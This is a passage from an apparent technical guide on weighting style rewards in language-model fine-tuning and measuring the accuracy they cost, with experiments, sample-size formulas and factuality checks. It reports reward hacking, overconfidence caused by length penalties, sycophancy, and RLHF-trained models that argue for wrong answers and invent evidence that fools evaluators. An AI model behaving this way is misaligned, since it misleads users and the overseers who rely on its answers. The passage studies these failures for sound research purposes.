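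The risk is smaller when the gated style is brevity. In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues also tried giving only correct answers a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and its averages over five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | Average over the limit (%) | AIME over the limit (%) |
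|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, no gate | 68.3 | 50.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, no gate | 68.9 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gate | 68.3 | 53.3 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gate | 70.3 | 57.7 | 4.9 | 12.3 |

Without the gate, training made AIME answers much shorter but less accurate. With the gate and GDPO, they became more accurate than before training, and seven eighths of them stayed within the length limit. The hardest problems evidently needed longer answers, and the gate stopped rewarding the model for stopping early. With GRPO, the gate helped on AIME but not on average, so it isn't enough by itself. The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers on the two benchmarks the researchers plotted.

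For open-ended questions, no program can mark the whole answer right or wrong. A developer can require a factuality score above some threshold instead, but the method is then only as reliable as that score. The policy also gets no style training on questions it always gets wrong, so its answers to those questions may lack the wanted style.

### Stopping at a target

A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a target. The developer might ask for the highest main reward among policies with an average style score of at least θ. The training algorithm then adjusts w as it goes:

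new w = old w + η·(θ − average style score), but never below 0

The constant η sets the size of each adjustment. w rises while the policy is below the style target and falls, possibly to zero, once the policy exceeds it.

In the four-answer example, 45% of answers are confident with the main reward alone. If the developer asks for 60%, w settles at about 0.59, accuracy is 70.8%, and 21.3% of answers are confidently wrong. A weighted sum with w = 0.59 gives exactly the same policy. The constraint helps to find a weight and limits how much the style increases, but it doesn't stop wrong answers from earning the bonus. If the multiplier stays fixed throughout training, the method no longer searches for a weight. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed multipliers and acknowledges that this is ordinary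 reward shaping and doesn't solve the constrained problem.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested constraints on GPT-2, an early language model they trained to write replies in everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other came from a classifier that judged whether the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information. For the final evaluation, they averaged several other measures of the wording's quality and diversity.

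They first trained on each reward alone and found that the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called a reward's value at this peak its proxy point and used proxy points as targets. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two peaks found separately. A developer who sets a target for formality while also rewarding brevity should therefore look for the best combination of the two.

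Two forms of the constraint did better than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had picked the best weights from 10 trial runs. Both kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring the rewards to reach their targets. One allowed rewards to go higher, and the intent score drifted past its target. The other held the rewards at their targets by letting a weight become negative, and it did slightly better. Removing the bonus for a style may therefore not stop it from growing if another reward also encourages it. A third form, which maximized the rewards but did not allow them to exceed their targets, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

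The targets had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise quickly but level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization. With good targets, the version that held rewards at those targets also remained more stable than fixed weights when training ran three times as long as planned. The researchers could find targets within a single run, but they still needed the evaluation score to adjust them. That score didn't measure truth, so the same method could hold a style at a level that scores best but is too high for accuracy.

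Another problem is that the usual convergence guarantee for this kind of training applies to the average of all the policies along the way, but the developer releases the last one, which may still be swinging above and below the target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents an algorithm designed to make the final policy converge.

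## Choosing the weight with trial runs

The covariance rule predicts whether a small style weight will raise or lower accuracy, but developers need training runs to find out by how much. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues penalized length very heavily. If two answers were equally good and equally common before training, but one was 10 tokens shorter, the ideal policy would give the shorter one over 10¹⁷ times as often. In the actual runs, answers became about 17% shorter.

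### The procedure

1. Sample several answers to each of a few hundred questions with known solutions from the reference policy. Calculate the covariance of the style score with correctness, and with any off-target feature that matters, such as hedging. If the covariance with correctness is clearly negative, start with smaller weights.
2. Write down the style target and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and calibration, compared with training at w = 0.
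3. Train at several weights, including zero, with several seeds at each. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the prompts. Keep β, the data and the number of steps the same throughout.
4. Have every trained policy answer the same test questions, and measure style, accuracy, calibration and the off-target features on those answers.
5. Take the smallest weight that reaches the style target within the limits. Count a loss as within its limit only if its whole confidence interval is.
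6. Train and test that weight again with new seeds and new questions, because the winner of a comparison has often been lucky.

The developer sets the limits before training because someone who already likes a model will be tempted to accept whatever it lost. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also sets its bounds in advance. The method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that it finds no difference between them. In a weight sweep, the developer can compare the zero-weight runs with one another in the same way.

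In this invented sweep, the style target is 0.70, accuracy may fall by at most 2 points, and calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) may rise by at most 0.02. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| w | Style score | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in calibration error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | – | – | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.2 (−1.2 to +0.8) | +0.002 (−0.006 to +0.010) | Too little style |
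| 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.6 (−1.6 to +0.4) | +0.008 (0.000 to +0.016) | Passes |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) | +0.014 (+0.004 to +0.024) | Undecided |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | −4.1 (−5.3 to −2.9) | +0.045 (+0.033 to +0.057) | Fails |

The developer chooses w = 0.2. At w = 0.4, both measured losses are within their limits, but the true losses may not be, so the developer would need more seeds or questions to approve that weight.

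A sweep needs more than two or three weights because accuracy can drop suddenly as the weight rises. *COLLATOR* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several AI agents, reports a sweep of a token penalty. Doubling the penalty from 0.75 to 1.5 cut token use by 30% to 33% and changed accuracy by at most 0.66 points. Doubling it again saved more tokens but reduced accuracy more. Someone who had tried only the first two values might have concluded that saving tokens doesn't reduce accuracy.

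### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues' experiment shows what such a sweep can reveal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was

R = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

where r came from the Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters that did so badly on hedged answers in Fein and colleagues' tests. This is the usual combined reward, with λ as the style weight and brevity as the style. The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four seeds each, which makes 12 runs. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four answers to a prompt and at most 256 tokens in an answer.

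They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. The model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether it matched the known answer. They also asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tested for sycophancy by having a user question the model's first answer. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

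| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
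| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers made wrong after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, the models' answers were correct 41% of the time but expressed 84% confidence. The answers had become shorter, as intended, and MMLU scores had held steady, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

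The zero-penalty runs show that the penalty caused the damage. RLHF without the penalty left accuracy, confidence and AUROC almost unchanged, although other researchers have suspected RLHF itself of making models more assertive. It also made answers 12 tokens longer. The penalty at λ = 8 therefore shortened answers by 34 tokens, but a comparison with the original model would show only 22. The sycophancy rate at λ = 8 is lower than before training but slightly higher than at λ = 0, so the choice of baseline reverses the apparent direction of the effect.

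How the penalty did this is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty removes hedges because they take up tokens, and that the reward model already gives higher scores to answers without them. But in the test, the models had to state their confidence as a number, and "90%" is no longer than "70%", so the habit of dropping hedges would have to carry over from wording to numbers. The researchers didn't test directly whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence. Greater confidence doesn't explain why the models got more questions wrong, either. They might have declined to answer more often, for example, which the researchers considered unlikely but didn't measure. The experiment also used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

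### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. A developer removes or penalizes one feature that earns undeserved reward, and training then moves the policy along another feature that is correlated with it. They sort the possible outcomes by comparing two trained policies, one with the repair and one without:

| Answer quality | No other undeserved feature changes | Another undeserved feature changes |
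|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

With TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality and stated confidence as the other feature, λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution. Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because quality does improve, and the other feature has to be measured to see that it changed too.

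A weight sweep can distinguish the two causes of overcorrection by testing the repair at partial strengths. If some partial strength improves quality, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the repair has removed something useful, as when a length penalty cuts necessary detail.

With real data, every measurement changes a little, so the classification needs tolerance bands. By default, Lamparth and colleagues count a change as real if it is larger than chance would usually produce. This works for describing an experiment but not for approving a weight, because a smaller study has wider bands, so fewer changes count as real. At λ = 4, the drop in TriviaQA accuracy wasn't significant, which they attribute to having only four seeds. The interval extends down to 0.47, 9 points below the zero-penalty average, so λ = 4 would not qualify under a 2-point limit fixed in advance.

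### Why scores on a fixed set of texts can't settle it

Their first theorem, as mentioned earlier, is that scores on a fixed set of texts can't always distinguish success from harm. The proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length from it. In the fixed texts, the features are unrelated. The proof then applies the same repair to four reference policies whose own answers relate the features differently. With β = 1 and changes in standard deviations, an example looks like this:

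| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same texts, with the same rewards and true quality, so any score calculated from these is also the same. The outcome depends on whether the policy's own longer answers tend to be better or more confident. Reweighting samples from the reference policy can capture this, but it is unreliable when rare answers matter.

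By the second theorem, a developer can tell which of the table's outcomes occurred by comparing the answers of policies trained with and without the repair, using their average quality and the average of each other feature. This follows almost directly from how the table defines the outcomes. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed every feature that matters, so a real test can show only that none of the measured features took over.

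Tests on fixed texts take little compute and are still useful for discarding bad rewards. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models of varying accuracy. The reward models' benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

### The survey of 30 published methods

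None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey of bias repairs meets the second theorem's requirements. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve report better policies but track too few other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen don't isolate or measure the repair's effect on policy quality.

The survey mostly shows missing evidence, and a work that didn't measure confidence may still have left it unchanged. Some of the evidence of failure is also weak. For two of the five works, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-n tests, where the losing repairs won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the unrepaired reward. One of these repairs is Fein and colleagues' method, which several of the same researchers developed. In a third work, on a length penalty for DPO, the original researchers called the decline insignificant. Lamparth and colleagues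 estimate that it was significant, but each setting had only one training run. Finally, the survey covers attempts to remove biases, so it can't show how often deliberate style rewards do harm.

### How many questions to ask

Small changes in accuracy take surprisingly many questions to detect. Suppose accuracy is 56% at w = 0 and 54% with a style reward, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If the two policies answer different questions, each needs

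n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The numbers are 7.84 × (0.2464 + 0.2484) / 0.0004, or about 9,700 questions per model. With 1,000 questions each, the smallest drop that the developer could detect this reliably is about 6 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, likewise warns that on a few thousand questions a 2-point gap is often within the noise.

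Ruling out a drop in accuracy takes at least as many questions as detecting one. If the style reward doesn't change accuracy, about 9,700 questions per model give an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval stays within a 2-point limit. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point, the test needs four times as many questions, because the true drop is only 1 point from the limit instead of 2.

Asking both policies the same questions lowers these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the measured difference as

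[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)] / n

where A and B are the two policies' scores on a question. If both tend to fail on the same hard questions, the covariance is positive and the variance shrinks. Suppose that of every 100 questions, the style reward turns 6 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy again falls by 2 points, but the policies differ on only 10% of questions, and about 1,950 questions are enough. If they differed on 20%, the test would need about 3,900. Two unrelated policies with these accuracies would differ on about half, which brings the number back to 9,700.

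For right-or-wrong answers, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one policy is right and the other is wrong. A developer can estimate the share of such questions in advance by comparing two zero-weight runs.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from randomness in each policy's answers, which pairing doesn't remove. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of a policy's average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. The developer should average the answers to each question before calculating the error, since four answers to one question contain less information than answers to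 four questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because this changes the behavior under test.

Standard errors also need to account for related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Ignoring it would make the results look as precise as if the test had about nine times as many questions.

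### How many runs to train

More questions can't compensate for too few training runs, because runs with the same weight can turn out differently. If σ is the standard deviation of true accuracy among such runs, each weight needs at least

7.84 · 2σ² / (drop)²

seeds, even with unlimited questions. Detecting a 2-point drop takes about 4 seeds per weight if σ is 1 point, and 16 if it is 2 points. These are slight underestimates, because the formula assumes that the developer already knows σ.

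In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 23 points wide, although testing on 1,000 questions would by itself make it only about 6 points wide. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from differences between the four runs, whose accuracies must have had a standard deviation of at least 11 points. A developer who trained only one model at that penalty might have seen hardly any loss. At λ = 0, the interval is only 5 points wide, so the penalty seems to have made accuracy less predictable as well as lower on average.

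The evidence for the drop is also weaker than the interval makes it look. The researchers calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the seeds and questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* favors Welch's t-test, citing a 2018 study by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, because a bootstrap with few seeds produces too many false positives. A rough Welch's test, based on the widths of the intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the drop at λ = 8. The separate runs at λ = 4 moved in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation, but a replication with more seeds would be useful.

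A developer should also report every run. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that runs with identical settings learned at very different speeds, particularly when rewarded for conciseness and clarity. This happened with only one of the training algorithms. The researchers ran each method three times and reported the fastest run, which would hide the bad runs that a developer needs to see when choosing a style weight.

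### Trials that are shorter or smaller than the final run

A weight can look safe in a short trial and fail later. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a negative final number. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second reward. At every weight, the model ended up giving negative numbers almost every time, though smaller weights delayed this. By then, only 2% to 3% of its answers were right, compared with 31% when they rewarded correctness alone.

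Trial runs should therefore last as many steps as the final run, or at least until the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is as large as it will be at the end of the final run. It also helps to measure accuracy at several points. If accuracy is still falling when the trial ends, the weight hasn't passed, even if the drop so far is within the limit.

Running the trials on a smaller model saves a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tested a weight of 0.1 at two model sizes, both with the reward for negative numbers and with a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

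| Second reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Negative answer, weight 0.1 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Under 200 tokens, weight 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 |

The weight that ruined the smaller model did little harm to the larger one when the reward was for negative numbers, but it ruined both when the reward was for brevity, and the 4-billion-parameter model's answers shrank to a bare guess of about nine tokens. Li and colleagues found no weight that was reliably safe and recommend a gate that rewards brevity only in correct answers. With the gate, the larger model solved 58.1% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone. This result is much better but would still fail a 2-point limit.

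The effect of a given w can change with the size of the model. A larger model gets more questions right, and the covariance rule contains the factor A·(1 − A). If the trial model is right half the time on a typical question and the final model 90% of the time, this factor falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the same style gap between right and wrong answers moves accuracy about a third as much. The gap can also change, even in sign, because a larger model may hedge in different places. And if the larger model's answers vary less in quality but just as much in style, the same w gives style more influence. Likewise, the four outcomes in the first theorem's example differ only because the reference policies differ.

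The style target and the limits can carry over from the small model to the large one, but the weight is only a starting point. Before the final run, the developer should sample the large model's answers and recalculate the covariance and the spread of both scores. The developer should then train the large model at zero weight, at the chosen weight and at a smaller one. If the budget allows only one run at full size, the developer can save checkpoints and release the last one within the limits. But without a zero-weight run, the developer can't tell how much of any loss the style reward caused.

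## Checking factual accuracy

A developer running a weight sweep has to measure accuracy by checking answers, or the individual claims in them, against known facts. Overall ratings from people can't replace these checks, because raters miss more errors in confident or agreeable answers, and a style reward can make answers more confident or agreeable.

### Why human ratings miss errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer normally, cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group of checkers found an error, excluding refusals.

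| How the model had to answer | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Normally | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers of each kind, so the differences within their column could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

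Overall scores were no better for checking accuracy. A separate group of crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal did. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with a prompt it wasn't written for, they marked more factual errors in it, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

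Agreeing with the user has a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though truthfulness helped too. In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access saw a user state a misconception, then chose between an answer that corrected it and one that persuasively agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

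A reward model trained partly on such choices did worse. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible.

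### The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

A policy trained on human approval might learn to exploit these weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed to show this happening under ordinary RLHF. They trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators had 10 minutes to judge a program or 3 minutes to judge an answer about a story, and earned more for correct judgments.

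RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The next table compares the evaluators' mistakes before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
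| Stories, general reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favor only arguments that sounded right. When they re-ran the original code,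 the policy learned to pick the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving it and the policy the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near chance (50%). When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full stories therefore explains most of the improvement, but the original decline also depended on something else they had changed.

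The original researchers replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either. The critics object that the paper never mentions the omission. The critics' evidence is partial, since they retrained only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has retrained that model with the full text.

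The dispute is about what caused the change, and the measurements of the evaluators remain valid. Wen and colleagues showed that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right on questions it can't answer correctly, but not that well-designed RLHF produces such a model. A style reward can create the same conditions on questions that the policy can't answer and the main reward can't check. Even when judging the model before RLHF, evaluators with a financial incentive got 31% to 43% of their judgments wrong.

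People are more useful when they check statements one by one and have time to research each. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters researched each sentence online and labeled it accurate, inaccurate, disputed or unsupported. A developer can have people check a sample of an automatic grader's decisions this way.

### Short questions with known answers

The simplest check uses questions that have one short, undisputed answer:

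1. Ask every trained policy the same questions, without answer options.
2. Have a grader compare each final answer with the known one and mark it right, wrong or declined.
3. Report all three shares, and also the share of attempted questions that the policy got right.
4. Have people re-grade a sample, including answers from every policy.

The third mark matters because a style reward can change how often a model declines. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After style training, it gets 54 right and 26 wrong, and it declines 20. Its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 54% of all questions but risen from 60% to 67.5% of attempted ones, so the style reward can look harmful or helpful depending on which figure someone reports. The TriviaQA drop under a length penalty is hard to interpret for this reason.

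Common tests of factual accuracy include TriviaQA, from 2017; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; and MedQA, which comes from medical exams. These sets have been public for years, so models may have memorized some of the answers, and a style reward may leave those answers intact while damaging less familiar knowledge. Some answers also go out of date. Both problems affect the zero-weight policy too, so they distort a comparison between policies less than they distort either policy's score. New questions from the product's own subject area are still worth adding.

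### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so the usual method breaks it up. VeriScore, a widely used tool, works roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts the claims that someone could verify, and leaves out opinions and advice.
2. The tool searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. Another language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
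4. The tool counts the supported claims, F, and all the claims, T.

Precision is F/T, the share of claims that the evidence supports. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the search may have missed the evidence for it. Some systems therefore use separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't settle.

A model can raise its precision just by saying less. In this invented example, two models both improve from 70% to 90%:

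| | Claims | True | False | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70 | 70 |
| Says less | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90 | 90 |

The model that says less hasn't learned anything; it has only stopped making the 20 claims it was most likely to get wrong, 12 of which were true. Losing those true claims to avoid the false ones may be acceptable in a medical product but not in an encyclopedia, and you can't tell from precision alone that any were lost. A brevity reward is especially likely to make a model drop true claims in this way.

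Recall is meant to show the loss. It is the number of true claims divided by K, the number a complete answer should have. Here K = 30. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in answers to the same set of questions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* objects that this median is a poor guide to how many facts a question needs and can push recall above 100%, so it reports F, the number of true claims, instead. It is safest to report the numbers of true and unsupported claims along with precision.

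The developer also has to choose how to average precision across answers. Averaging each answer's precision gives an answer with one claim the same weight as an answer with 50, while pooling all the claims gives long answers more weight. Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, so the developer needs to decide how to count such answers before seeing the results.

Real models do learn to say less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three factuality rewards. Each question had a checklist of verified facts that the model already knew. The first reward was for covering the checklist, the second for getting checklist facts right when the answer mentioned them, and the third for the estimated truthfulness of every claim. The table shows results with K = 32 on LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers.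 F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Weights (coverage, checklist accuracy, truthfulness) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.508 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.490 | 0.695 | 0.545 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.568 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.422 |

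With truthfulness as the only factuality reward, precision rose by 29 points and recall fell by 29. On another test set, LongFact, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 37% of the time. With half the weight on truthfulness and the rest on the checklist, precision and recall both improved, and the judge preferred the resulting model's answers 95% of the time.

### Test sets for long answers

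*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (updated July 2026) uses six sets of questions. The last two columns show the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training to make it more factual.

| Test set | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 250 about specific objects, written by GPT-4 | 60.0 | 79.4 |
| FAVA | 141 requests for information | 48.3 | 70.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 241 factual requests from real users | 60.2 | 79.7 |
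| Biography | 183 requests for a person's biography | 25.9 | 47.1 |
| Factory-Hard | Difficult prompts that people have verified | 22.2 | 54.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 532 real prompts that earlier models often got wrong | 53.3 | 77.1 |

Each set has weaknesses. Questions written by GPT-4 may not resemble those of real users, and Biography takes all its names from Wikipedia, so it tests only one kind of knowledge. FAVA and Biography have fewer than 200 questions each, too few to detect a small drop. The same model's precision ranges from 22% to 60% across the sets, so a score means little without the name of the set. A developer should use at least one set of real users' prompts and one that is hard enough to leave room for change.

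All six results also depend on the same automatic checker. The researchers didn't have people verify the results because of the cost, which an earlier study had put at about $4 per answer. A developer can lower that cost by having people check only a random sample of claims.

### Keeping style out of the check

When a language model grades whole answers for accuracy, their tone may affect its grades. Extracting the claims first and judging them without the original wording avoids this. "I think the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", "The Eiffel Tower undoubtedly opened in 1889" and "You'll love this: the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889!" should all become "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". The verifier is then given only that claim and the evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes such a verifier, which receives one claim and ten retrieved documents.

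Style can still affect the extraction, because the extractor reads the original answer. It might skip a claim that follows "I think", or find more claims in a bulleted list than in a paragraph with the same facts. If the extractor skips hedged claims and a style reward removes the hedges, the extractor would start counting those claims, which would change the measured precision even if no fact in any answer had changed.

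A developer can test for this by rewriting a hundred or so answers in the rewarded style, keeping every fact the same, and running the whole check on both versions. F and T should barely change. If they change by as much as the effect the developer hopes to detect, the extractor needs fixing first. People should read some of the rewrites, because the model that produces them may add or drop a fact.

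For short questions, the grader should see only the question, the known answer and the policy's final answer, without the explanation around it. No grader should know which policy wrote an answer.

### Warmth training and accuracy

The clearest evidence that style and accuracy are linked comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

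For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite text with empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while preserving all factual details. They then checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

Each model answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation, before and after training. When the questions had no added context, error rates rose by an average of 4.9 points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA, and by 7.4 points overall. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

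The researchers also added a sentence to each question to see whether the context mattered:

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |

A test set of plain questions would underestimate the harm to users who are sad or mistaken. A developer who rewards warmth should add versions of each question in which the user expresses an emotion or a wrong belief.

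Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth was the cause:

- **General ability:** Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Length:** The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
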